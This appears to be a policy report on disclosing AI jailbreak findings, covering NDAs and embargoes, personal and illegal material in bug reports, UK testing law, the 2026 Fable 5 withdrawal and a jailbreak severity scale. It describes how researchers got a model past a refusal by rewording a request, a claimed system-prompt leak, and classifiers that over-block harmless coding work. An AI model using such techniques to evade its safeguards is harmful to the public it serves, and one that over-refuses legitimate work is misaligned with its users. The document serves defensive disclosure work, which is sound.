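The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so its policy is partly compliance with a rule it helped to establish. Another evaluator, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes its own assessment principles as an expansion of AEF-1.

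A disclosure deadline is useful only if the evaluator is willing to enforce it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent a developer from using the promise of future access to influence an evaluator's current work. An organisation that hopes to be invited back may agree too readily to extend an embargo. The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), addresses part of this problem. Published in September with more than 100 signatures, it calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and be open about their methods and findings. The letter concerns organisations with inside access, however, and individual bounty participants have far less power to negotiate.

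### Three secrecy rules compared

The closed bounties and Transluce's policy combine three basic rules in different ways. Each can apply to a universal jailbreak:

| | Permanent NDA | Timed embargo | Publication without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the finder withhold? | Everything about the finding, even after a fix | Everything about the finding, at first | The prompt, the dangerous answers and details that would help someone recreate them |
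| From whom? | Everyone outside the programme, unless the company consents | The public, while affected developers may receive a private warning | The public, while the developer receives what it needs for a repair |
| For how long? | No stated end | Generally up to 60 days under Transluce's policy | Indefinitely for the dangerous parts |
| What is the main cost? | Nobody outside can judge the danger or the company's response | A repair may still be incomplete at the deadline | Readers must partly trust the finder |

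A permanent NDA is the safest of the three against a leak by the finder, provided the finder obeys it, but it cannot stop someone else from making the same discovery. If there is a 10% chance each month that another person finds the jailbreak, the chance that nobody else has found it is 81% after two months but only 28% after a year. By then, secrecy may be leaving customers and other developers unaware of a danger that some attackers already know about. The case for publishing a warning therefore gets stronger each month, but the finder still has no good reason to publish the prompt itself, which would help the attackers who had not found it.

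A timed embargo restores the deadline, but it works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software faults. If a jailbreak is only partly fixed after 60 days, publishing the full report would help attackers. Extending the embargo until the fix is complete could delay publication forever, which would have the same effect as a permanent NDA.

Leaving out the prompt solves much of this problem. The finder can announce at the deadline that a universal jailbreak existed, which models it affected, how serious it was and how long the company took to respond. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) calls this practice "selective disclosure" and advises evaluators to withhold sensitive details if sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the validity of an evaluation.

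SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that a report can be useful without including details that would help an attacker. SecureBio received access to the OpenAI model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. An early version, tested with its separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on the same benchmark. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December.

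This was easier than disclosing a live jailbreak. OpenAI had invited the testers, the public could not yet use the model, and every version with full production safeguards had consistently refused the requests. Someone who reports an attack on a released product has less cooperation to rely on and more to lose from careless wording. Even a general description of a method may let a skilled reader rebuild the prompt, so someone has to judge how general the description must be.

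Secrecy also prevents readers from checking a jailbreak. If a company called the finding trivial, the finder could not publish the evidence in response. An independent expert with access to the full report could settle the dispute privately and publish a verdict, much as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for disputes over grading. For biological jailbreaks, the best arrangement is probably to keep prompts and answers secret indefinitely, set a deadline after which finders may disclose everything else, and let them warn governments and other affected developers from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt this arrangement by amending their NDAs, without waiting for a new institution.

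Models with published weights need separate treatment because the developer cannot repair copies that other people already hold, however long an embargo lasts. The finder should still tell the developer, which can protect its next release. Businesses that run existing copies also need a warning, because they may be able to put their own classifier in front of the model. They can act on the warning without the prompt becoming public.

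## Personal data, hazardous output and illegal material inside a report: 2025 to 2026

The NDAs in the closed bounties bar finders from sharing what they know, but a report can also leak after they submit it. Copies of the prompt, the model's answer and any personal data may end up with a bounty platform, in a shared mailbox, in a ticketing system and on the laptops of everyone who helps with triage. Anthropic's public bounty policy has detailed rules on how finders must treat other people's data, but none on how the company's staff must store a report or when they must delete it.

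### How sensitive material gets into a report

A finder who opens a chatbot and sees a stranger's conversation will probably take a screenshot, because the company may not believe the report without one. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces, and paste in documents from work, so one screenshot can reveal private information about the stranger, their family and their employer.

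A model can also produce personal details when no other user's data has leaked. It may have memorised an email address from its training text, found it on a web page during a search, or made up a plausible one that happens to belong to somebody. The finder usually can't tell which happened, so the company has to find out.

People include hazardous instructions in their reports to prove that a jailbreak worked, and bounties can make this worse. Anthropic's closed bounty pays on a sliding scale, which gives participants a reason to submit the most dangerous text they can extract.

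Longpre and colleagues describe image and video generators as particularly prone to producing illegal sexual images of children. These generators can also turn an ordinary photograph of a real adult into a sexual one.

The finder's personal details need protection too. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want to know the reporter's country, partly because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. FLARE-AI, the reporting form the researchers built, is supposed to scramble reporters' identities irreversibly, yet the sample report in their paper shows the reporter's email address in plain text. Anthropic promises not to disclose a finder's name and contact details without consent unless the law requires it.

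### What finders should leave out

Anthropic's public bounty policy tells finders to leave other people's data alone and forbids them to download or keep any data they come across. A finder who sees such data by accident must mention it in the report.

These rules conflict with Anthropic's rule that it pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem, because a finder who keeps no data may have little to show. The best solution is to design a test that involves no strangers. For a predictable fault, like the photo album that anyone could open by changing a digit, the finder can create two accounts and show that one can read the other's data.

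That doesn't work for a fault that shows random conversations to random users. The finder can instead note the time, the account and any conversation ID, and black out everything in the screenshot except the few words staff need to locate the record. Read strictly, Anthropic's rule forbids finders from keeping even this while they wait for staff to reply. It would be more practical to let them keep a redacted copy until the company confirms it has found the problem.

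Finders can protect strangers again when they publish. Transluce reserves the right to redact sensitive personal information that it discovers during an evaluation.

A jailbreak report need not include the model's answer, because the company can usually reproduce the jailbreak from the prompt, the model version and the number of attempts. The finder can describe the answer in a sentence and offer to send the full text through a secure channel if a specialist needs it.

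### What the company owes in return

The company can't redact everything in a report, because people have to test the prompt and judge the answer. But it can control who reads each part and how long copies exist.

The first control is a list, by name, of the people who may read a report. In many companies, every engineer can search the ordinary bug tracker, so hundreds of people could read a working jailbreak filed there. Listing a team instead of individuals is not much better, since people join and leave. The list should also include outsiders such as a bounty platform's triage staff, who may open a report before any employee does. The company's contract with the platform should bind them to the same rules.

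Reports need to be encrypted in storage as well as in transit. FLARE-AI uses TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic, but that protection ends when the message arrives. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and their system keeps no copies by default. A company that has to fix the flaws must store the reports, so it should encrypt the sensitive parts with keys that only the named readers can use.

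An access log records who opened each part of a report and when. If a prompt turns up on a public forum, the log shows which employees had opened it. It can also show that someone has been looking through a stranger's conversation without a reason.

Companies should store prompts and outputs separately, because different people need them and they stay dangerous for different lengths of time. A prompt becomes much less useful to attackers once the company blocks it, although it may still work elsewhere. Accurate instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous remain hazardous even after the company updates its classifier. Separation gives only partial protection, since someone who steals the prompt and has access to an unrepaired model could generate the output again. Its main benefit is that engineers who need the prompt never have to handle the hazardous output.

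Each part of a report also needs its own rule for when to delete it. Staff can delete a stranger's data once they have traced the leak and dealt with the people affected. After a specialist has graded a hazardous answer, the company can usually keep the grade and delete the text. Engineers will want to try the prompt on later models, so a date to review whether to keep it makes more sense than a fixed deletion date.

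A company that deletes material from a report also has to delete the copies in email attachments, in backups and on the bounty platform. Deletion is even harder if the company has trained a classifier on the report, because deleting the file does not remove what the classifier learned from it. Staff should therefore remove personal data before training.

Software can help strip personal data from reports. FLARE-AI scans free-text fields for it and sends incident databases only public information, while developers receive the full technical details. A person still needs to check the result, because such a scanner should easily recognise an email address by its form but is more likely to miss a sentence that identifies someone indirectly, such as one about the only dentist in a named village.

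### Marking who may read what

Security teams already have a simple way to mark information that they share. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* is a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on. FIRST is an international association of teams that respond to computer security incidents. Version 2.0 of the protocol, which FIRST made authoritative in August 2022, has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

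| Label | Who may read the information | Possible use in an AI report |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Named recipients only | A working prompt or a hazardous answer |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The summary that staff use for triage |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | Advice to businesses that run the model |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, without publication | A general warning to other security teams |
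| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public notice after a fix |

*System for classifying sensitive information* adds that people sometimes pass on RED information only in person or by word of mouth. If nobody has defined the community for a GREEN message, doc.surf's *Traffic Light Protocol* advises readers to assume it means the cybersecurity and defence community, which is far too many people to receive a working jailbreak. Plain AMBER can also let a report reach too many people, because it allows sharing with clients, and a large AI company may have thousands of business clients.

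In *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, tells senders to put the TLP label in an email's subject line and directly before the information itself. The sender can add restrictions, such as a ban on pasting the text into an AI tool. A recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must get the sender's explicit permission.

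Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels only cover sharing. They don't require encryption or a deletion date, and a recipient who ignores one may face no penalty unless a contract or a law applies. The sender also chooses the label, which is a poor fit when the data belongs to a stranger. If a finder marked a leaked conversation TLP:CLEAR, the company would still have to protect it.

### When a leak becomes a notifiable breach

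The main European law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes, hold no more than those purposes require, and keep it no longer than necessary. All three principles apply to a bug report that contains a stranger's conversation.

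The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. As adopted, the law requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. When the risk is high, the company must also tell the people concerned. It must keep a record of all breaches, even those it doesn't have to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring companies to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

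A vulnerability alone is not a breach under this definition. Suppose a finder uses two test accounts to show that a chatbot can display one user's conversation to another. If the company's logs show that nobody else triggered the fault, no personal data has reached the wrong person and the company has no breach to report.

The case changes if the finder saw a real stranger's conversation. If the finder read one page about holiday plans, reported it the same day and deleted the copy, the company might reasonably rate the risk as low and record the breach without notifying anyone. A page about someone's HIV treatment would make that judgement much harder. If the logs showed that 3,000 other users had also seen strangers' conversations, the finder's conduct would hardly matter, because the breach would extend far beyond the page the finder read.

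HackerOne suggests that a safe harbour may help here because many privacy laws distinguish between authorised and unauthorised activity, though it acknowledges that the law is unclear about what counts as reportable. This argument is reasonable for access that happened only because a researcher was testing. It does not apply to access by the other 3,000 users, whom nobody authorised, so the company still has to check its logs.

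American state laws often define breaches more narrowly. In California, for example, a leaked email address requires notification only if it leaks with a password or security answer that would open an account. The same leak may therefore require notice in one place but not in another.

Ordinary triage can also be too slow for the 72-hour limit. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, so someone who reports a leak on a Friday evening might hear nothing until Wednesday. The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, but a regulator is unlikely to accept an unread mailbox as an excuse for days of delay. Reports that mention other people's data need a faster queue, with someone on duty at weekends.

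### One report divided among six readers

Suppose a finder has a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards about one time in twenty. One of the successful answers contains two pages of hazardous biology and, in the middle of them, a stranger's email address. The finder sends the company everything in one message. The company could divide it like this:

| Reader | What they receive | What they do not receive | Label |
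|---|---|---|---|
| Intake worker | Product, version, success rate and a list of the kinds of sensitive material in the report | The prompt, the answer and the address | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Safety engineer | The prompt, the model version and the settings | The original answer and the address | TLP:RED |
| Biology specialist | The answer, with the address removed | The prompt | TLP:RED |
| Privacy officer | The address, the time and the conversation ID | The prompt and the biology | TLP:RED |
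| Other developers | A warning, then the prompt for a named contact at each company | The answer and the address | TLP:RED |
| The public | After a fix, the fact that the jailbreak existed, its severity, the models affected and the company's response time | The prompt, the answer and the address | TLP:CLEAR |

The intake worker decides where the report should go without needing to open it. A form can ask the finder to tick boxes for hazardous output and personal data, then put the attachments straight into the restricted store. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted clear routes to their security, privacy, safeguards and user support teams, and FLARE-AI chooses among such teams based on the type of harm the finder selects. An email address for reports can't do any of this, because whoever reads the mailbox sees everything sent to it.

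If a jailbreak succeeds 5% of the time, the 59 attempts the **safety engineer** needs for a good chance of reproducing it will produce about three new dangerous answers. Withholding the original answer from the engineer achieves little if the test then shows the engineer new ones. The testing tool should send its outputs to the restricted store and show the engineer only whether each attempt got past the safeguards.

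The biology specialist judges whether the answer is correct and how much it adds to what textbooks contain. The urgency of the repair depends largely on that judgement. The specialist doesn't need to see the prompt, and shouldn't be able to produce more answers by accident.

The privacy officer has to establish where the address came from. An engineer can use the conversation ID to search the logs for the address. If it came from another user's session, the company should treat the case as a probable breach and start the assessment at once. If the model memorised it from training data, security may not have failed, but the person still has rights over how the company uses their data. If the model found it on the person's own public web page, the privacy risk may be slight.

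**Other developers** need the prompt to test their own models, and if it works, they can produce their own answers. Sending them the biological content from the original answers would create more copies of dangerous material without helping anyone fix the flaw. Before sending the prompt, the company should agree on a named contact and a secure channel with each developer.

Dividing a report takes time and can hide connections between its parts. If the prompt makes the model search the web, the privacy officer may need to know that to explain where the address came from. One person should therefore hold an index of the case and be able to approve further access, which the log would record. A start-up with four employees can't fill all these roles, but it can keep the sensitive parts out of its general bug tracker and bring in an outside biologist. No company should wait for the paperwork before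 blocking a dangerous prompt.

### Anthropic's right to keep everything

Anthropic's closed-bounty terms give it indefinite rights over submissions. Those rights would cover all three parts of the invented report, but each part needs to be handled differently.

It is defensible to store the prompt for a long time, because a later model may be open to an attack that the company blocked a year earlier, and engineers can only check this if they still have the prompt. Sharing it with another developer that faces the same attack would also be useful. However, the term does not limit who can receive the prompt, so it would also allow Anthropic to publish one that still works.

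There is less reason to keep the biology answer. Anthropic may need some examples to train a classifier, but each additional dangerous text is less useful as the collection grows, and leaking it would be no less harmful. A good rule would be to keep the specialist's grade and delete the text on a set date unless a named person extends the deadline.

Indefinite storage is hardest to justify for the stranger's email address. The participant can't consent for the stranger, and the term's reference to "related purposes" is too vague to show why Anthropic needs the address. Where the GDPR applies, Anthropic must have its own legal basis for keeping the address and must delete it once it is no longer needed. The term frees Anthropic only from further obligation to the participant, so it doesn't affect the stranger's rights.

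The term is a permission and doesn't show what Anthropic does in practice. The company may well have strict internal rules on access and deletion, but participants can't hold it to rules it hasn't published. Participants are answering set questions about biology, so strangers' data is less likely to appear than in an ordinary leak report.

Anthropic's public bounty has a better term than its closed one. To address vulnerabilities, Anthropic gets full rights to use the report data and to share details with third parties as needed. That purpose would cover warning another affected company but hardly publishing a stranger's address. Neither term sets a date for deleting the data. Anthropic could fix the closed bounty's term by limiting it to prompts and answers, excluding personal data, and promising to review at set intervals whether it still needs the remaining data.

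### Sexual images of children

None of these arrangements is safe for child sexual abuse material, because possessing or sending it can be a crime no matter how carefully the company stores it.

Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material. They also mention that Google's bounty programme sends researchers to its form for reporting illegal content, so the count may slightly understate the guidance available, though a finder would have to know to look there.

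One of the first questions in FLARE-AI is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Answering "yes" stops the ordinary submission and brings up guidance on where to report the material. The paper lists this question third in one passage and first in another, but either position would stop a finder before the upload page.

One question may not catch every case. At first, FLARE-AI showed its guidance only to people who chose "sexualization" as the type of harm. Child-safety specialists pointed out that others might choose "harms to children" or a human rights category, so the researchers made those choices trigger the guidance too. Developers also wanted a second check at the end, where the finder confirms that no such material is attached.

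The specialists recommended splitting the report in two. The person reporting would send the evidence, including the prompts and any images, to a body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom, following that body's instructions. They would send a separate report without this material through FLARE-AI. Some wanted the second report to contain no free text, only the name of the model and a note that someone had flagged the risk.

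FLARE-AI takes the more cautious approach of blocking these reports entirely. That protects the finder and the people who run the form, but the developer may not learn that its model produces illegal images. The two-part approach seems better, as long as the form for the second part accepts no attachments. A developer that knows only the model's name and the type of failure can at least start its own investigation through lawyers and the proper authorities.

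A company that receives an image of apparent child sexual abuse anyway should not simply delete it. US law requires online service providers to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. Since 2024, it has also required them to preserve what they report for a year. The company needs a procedure for immediately moving the file from the ordinary queue to a very small trained team.

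### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

British law creates a similar difficulty for companies that want to test their own models. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet confirms that it is already illegal to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images made with AI. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that companies are therefore "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether a model can produce such images. As a result, they can't confirm that their safeguards work.

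The government first proposed a testing power limited to image generators for child sexual abuse. In November 2025 it widened the proposal to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent, as the Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025).

Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026. They allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The list includes making or possessing indecent images of children, creating a fake intimate image of an adult, and asking someone else to create one. The regulations can also attach conditions to an authorisation, provide for fees, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

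The sections protect a tester only after both Houses of Parliament have approved the regulations in draft, as section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires, and the Secretary of State has then authorised that particular tester. Before that, the ordinary offences apply in full.

Even a working scheme would suit companies and specialist organisations better than independent finders. Someone who finds the problem by accident while testing something else has no authorisation and can't get it afterwards. It is also unclear how far the defence would protect the staff who receive a report. The Act covers activities "in connection with" testing, which might include reading an authorised tester's results, but the person reading them would presumably need authorisation too. The regulations should settle this.

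For fake intimate images of adults, a tester can often avoid the problem by using their own photograph or one of an adult who has agreed to the test. There is no similar workaround for images of children.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may affect reports that contain no images. It creates an offence of possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in July 2026. A "thing" includes information in electronic form. Read literally, that definition could cover a jailbreak prompt written to make an image model produce such images.

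Someone who received the thing without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time has a defence. A company that publicly invites jailbreak reports might struggle to show that it hadn't asked. It could more plausibly rely on a separate defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The government's factsheet states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and targets people who optimise models for abuse, so a prosecution over an honest report seems unlikely. Companies would still be wise to tell finders to leave such prompts out of the ordinary form.

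A finder should not upload an illegal image to a shared platform as proof either. Rules that the regulator Ofcom completed in November 2026 would require platforms that host users' content to permanently ban adults who share child sexual abuse material, with possible exceptions for people who promptly report images they didn't want (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

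Britain may also require AI companies to report child sexual abuse content. Section 248 of the Act lets ministers extend online safety duties, including this one, to AI services. The Secretary of State must either lay draft regulations before Parliament or report on progress by 31 December 2026.

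## The Fable 5 report of June 2026 and the severity scale that followed

In June 2026 a report from Amazon's researchers led the US government to restrict Anthropic's two most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. The report described a jailbreak that got one of the models to find software vulnerabilities. Neither side disputed that the model had given the answers, but they disagreed about how dangerous the answers were, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale with other companies and opened a new channel for such reports.

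### How the report reached the government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards passed queries on some subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Anthropic's strongest models to secure important software.

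Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up its researchers' findings during a White House call about something else. Fortune (2026) reported that officials sent Jassy to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, but added that the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models were a concern.

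Amazon shared the report with officials that night, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

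The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls, the rules on which foreigners may receive sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off all users. Willison (2026), a blogger who ran a script to detect the cutoff, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

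It is less clear when Anthropic first saw the report. Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic before the government acted, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, which gives no date. By Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. In an earlier version of its statement, which Willison copied, Anthropic called the document simply "the report", so it seems to have become less sure that the government was reading the same one. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. That complaint could be about Anthropic's response to an early warning from Amazon or its response in Friday's phone calls.

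Even if the report had reached Anthropic on release day, the company would have had only three business days before the order. CISA's guide allows about that long just to acknowledge a report. The maker of a model with such strong hacking skills ought to move faster than the guide requires, but few companies could have reproduced the jailbreak, trained a fix and tested it with the finder in three business days.

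### What the two sides disagreed about

The order did not explain the government's concern in detail, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed sources. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) lists Jassy's warning, worries about unauthorised Chinese access and fears of cyberattacks. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

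Fable 5 was a very capable hacking tool, available to the public only because it had safeguards. If outsiders could get past those safeguards within days, officials had reason to worry about what the next attempt would produce, even if the first one produced little.

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its results. Its statement on 12 June described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The first statement had not mentioned this code, which is the result most likely to alarm a government.

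By then, Anthropic had tested whether other models could do the same. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that every model it tried had reproduced the exploit demonstration, and it named eight, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's explanation for the lapse depends on the safety margin in its classifiers. It deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It classes jailbreaks that are less severe than universal ones as narrow if they unlock a specific harmful behaviour, or minor if they unlock only requests within the margin. It considered Amazon's jailbreak minor.

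Anthropic gave a copy of the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and said she was not being paid for her opinion. Her attack on bounty NDAs suggests she is willing to criticise AI companies. In an interview with *The Atlantic* that Willison quotes, Moussouris said the researchers had given Fable deliberately insecure code. The model refused one request about the code but complied with a differently worded one, and the researchers did further work by hand. She called this "the model working as intended" for defence. On Luta Security's site, she argued that defenders need a model to find a bug, repair it and test the repair, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at all three.

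Her point about usefulness is sound, but she goes too far in saying that nobody bypassed a guardrail. The model refused the first request and answered the second, and Anthropic later wrote of a "reported bypass". The researchers got past a safeguard, but what they obtained had little value to an attacker.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence for the second half of that sentence, because anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat them. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers may have tried it only on easy vulnerabilities, and it might have worked on harder ones. The best check would be to use the technique on vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in the report.

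On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the model. It also argued more broadly that every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow jailbreak, so a rule of recalling models over such jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. A government could answer that it meant to apply the rule only to models as capable as Mythos, but that would need a stated threshold, and the order did not contain one.

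### The repair and the return of the models

White House adviser David Sacks wrote publicly that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for about two weeks and trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after what CyberScoop describes as an agreement with the Commerce Department. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

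Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker, which matters more than the percentage. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

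The classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and in July Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". The repair may also have added little safety. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could spot the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. If those tests were right, a user asking about the bugs in Amazon's report could still get much the same answer from Opus 4.8. The classifier would be more useful against vulnerabilities too hard for Opus 4.8 to find.

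### The jailbreaks posted in public that week

Amazon's report is easily confused with a separate claim made the same week by a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator. Pliny posted screenshots of what they said was a bypass of Fable 5 on cybersecurity and chemistry, along with a file they described as the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic rejected the strongest version of the claim and had not confirmed that the file was genuine, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

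Anthropic's account and reporting by Axios and Fortune all trace the order to Amazon's findings, but 0DIN, the jailbreak bounty programme, wrote on its blog that Pliny's posts were the "proximate cause" of the shutdown. The posts may have made officials more nervous, but there is no good evidence that they prompted the order.

0DIN also wrote that eleven jailbreaks from its existing catalogue had worked on Fable 5 on the first day. 0DIN sells a scanning product, so it has a reason to publicise this number, but the number may still be correct. However, a count of jailbreaks is little help in judging danger without some measure of what each one unlocked.

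### How the severity scale works

Anthropic proposed such a measure when Fable 5 returned. It has been drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, including the company that reported the jailbreak. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

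Whoever grades a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability, which scores zero | It works across many |
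| Ease of weaponisation | How much skill and effort turns the known technique into an attack? | It takes expert prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or might as well be |

Capability gain depends on whether the model's answers would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak that only a very skilled prompter can operate might still produce work that would help a professional hacker.

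The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level that the company may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: an output that is serious enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; a weakness that the company can't mitigate soon; and a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings.

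*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the company's examples from the extremes of the scale, where grading is easy. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a standard database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

#### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a real vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell on different dates.

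Suppose first that the model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model in Anthropic's example can find it. The capability gain is large, so scoring continues. If the jailbreak works only for this one vulnerability, it scores zero for breadth. Its provisional level then depends on the size of the capability gain, how easily someone could turn the technique into an attack, and how widely the technique is known. The total might understate the danger because the breadth score doesn't reflect how many servers run Log4j. A company could then raise the final level, since Anthropic lists an unknown critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

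If a model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects it. The jailbreak is therefore rated CJS-0, even though the model did exactly the same thing as in the earlier case.

Amazon's report would probably get the same result. If weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, the capability gain was zero or close to it. A government official who believed the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities would have scored capability gain much higher. The scale would have narrowed the argument to a question both sides could test, perhaps in less than two weeks, though it would not have settled the argument itself.

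### Why secrecy changes the score

A jailbreak scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. Its severity can therefore rise even if the prompt stays the same. This makes sense as a measure of risk, because attackers can't use a technique they don't have. It also means that anyone who handles a report can raise its severity by leaking it.

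Amazon's report shows how quickly a jailbreak can become easier to discover. On Thursday, one company and some officials had the report. By Friday evening Anthropic had publicly summarised the method, and within four days of the order a magazine had described the requests closely enough for a reader to try them. If the jailbreak had been dangerous, its discoverability would have risen from near zero to near the maximum in less than a week, largely because people were arguing about how serious it was.

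Under this rule, a careful finder who tells nobody else may get a slower repair than one who posts the prompt online, because Anthropic uses severity to decide how urgently to respond. Publishing should speed up the emergency response, but if the triage team treats unpublished jailbreaks as minor, finders have a reason to publish. It would be better to set the repair deadline by what the jailbreak could do if it leaked, and use discoverability to decide whether staff need to work through the night.

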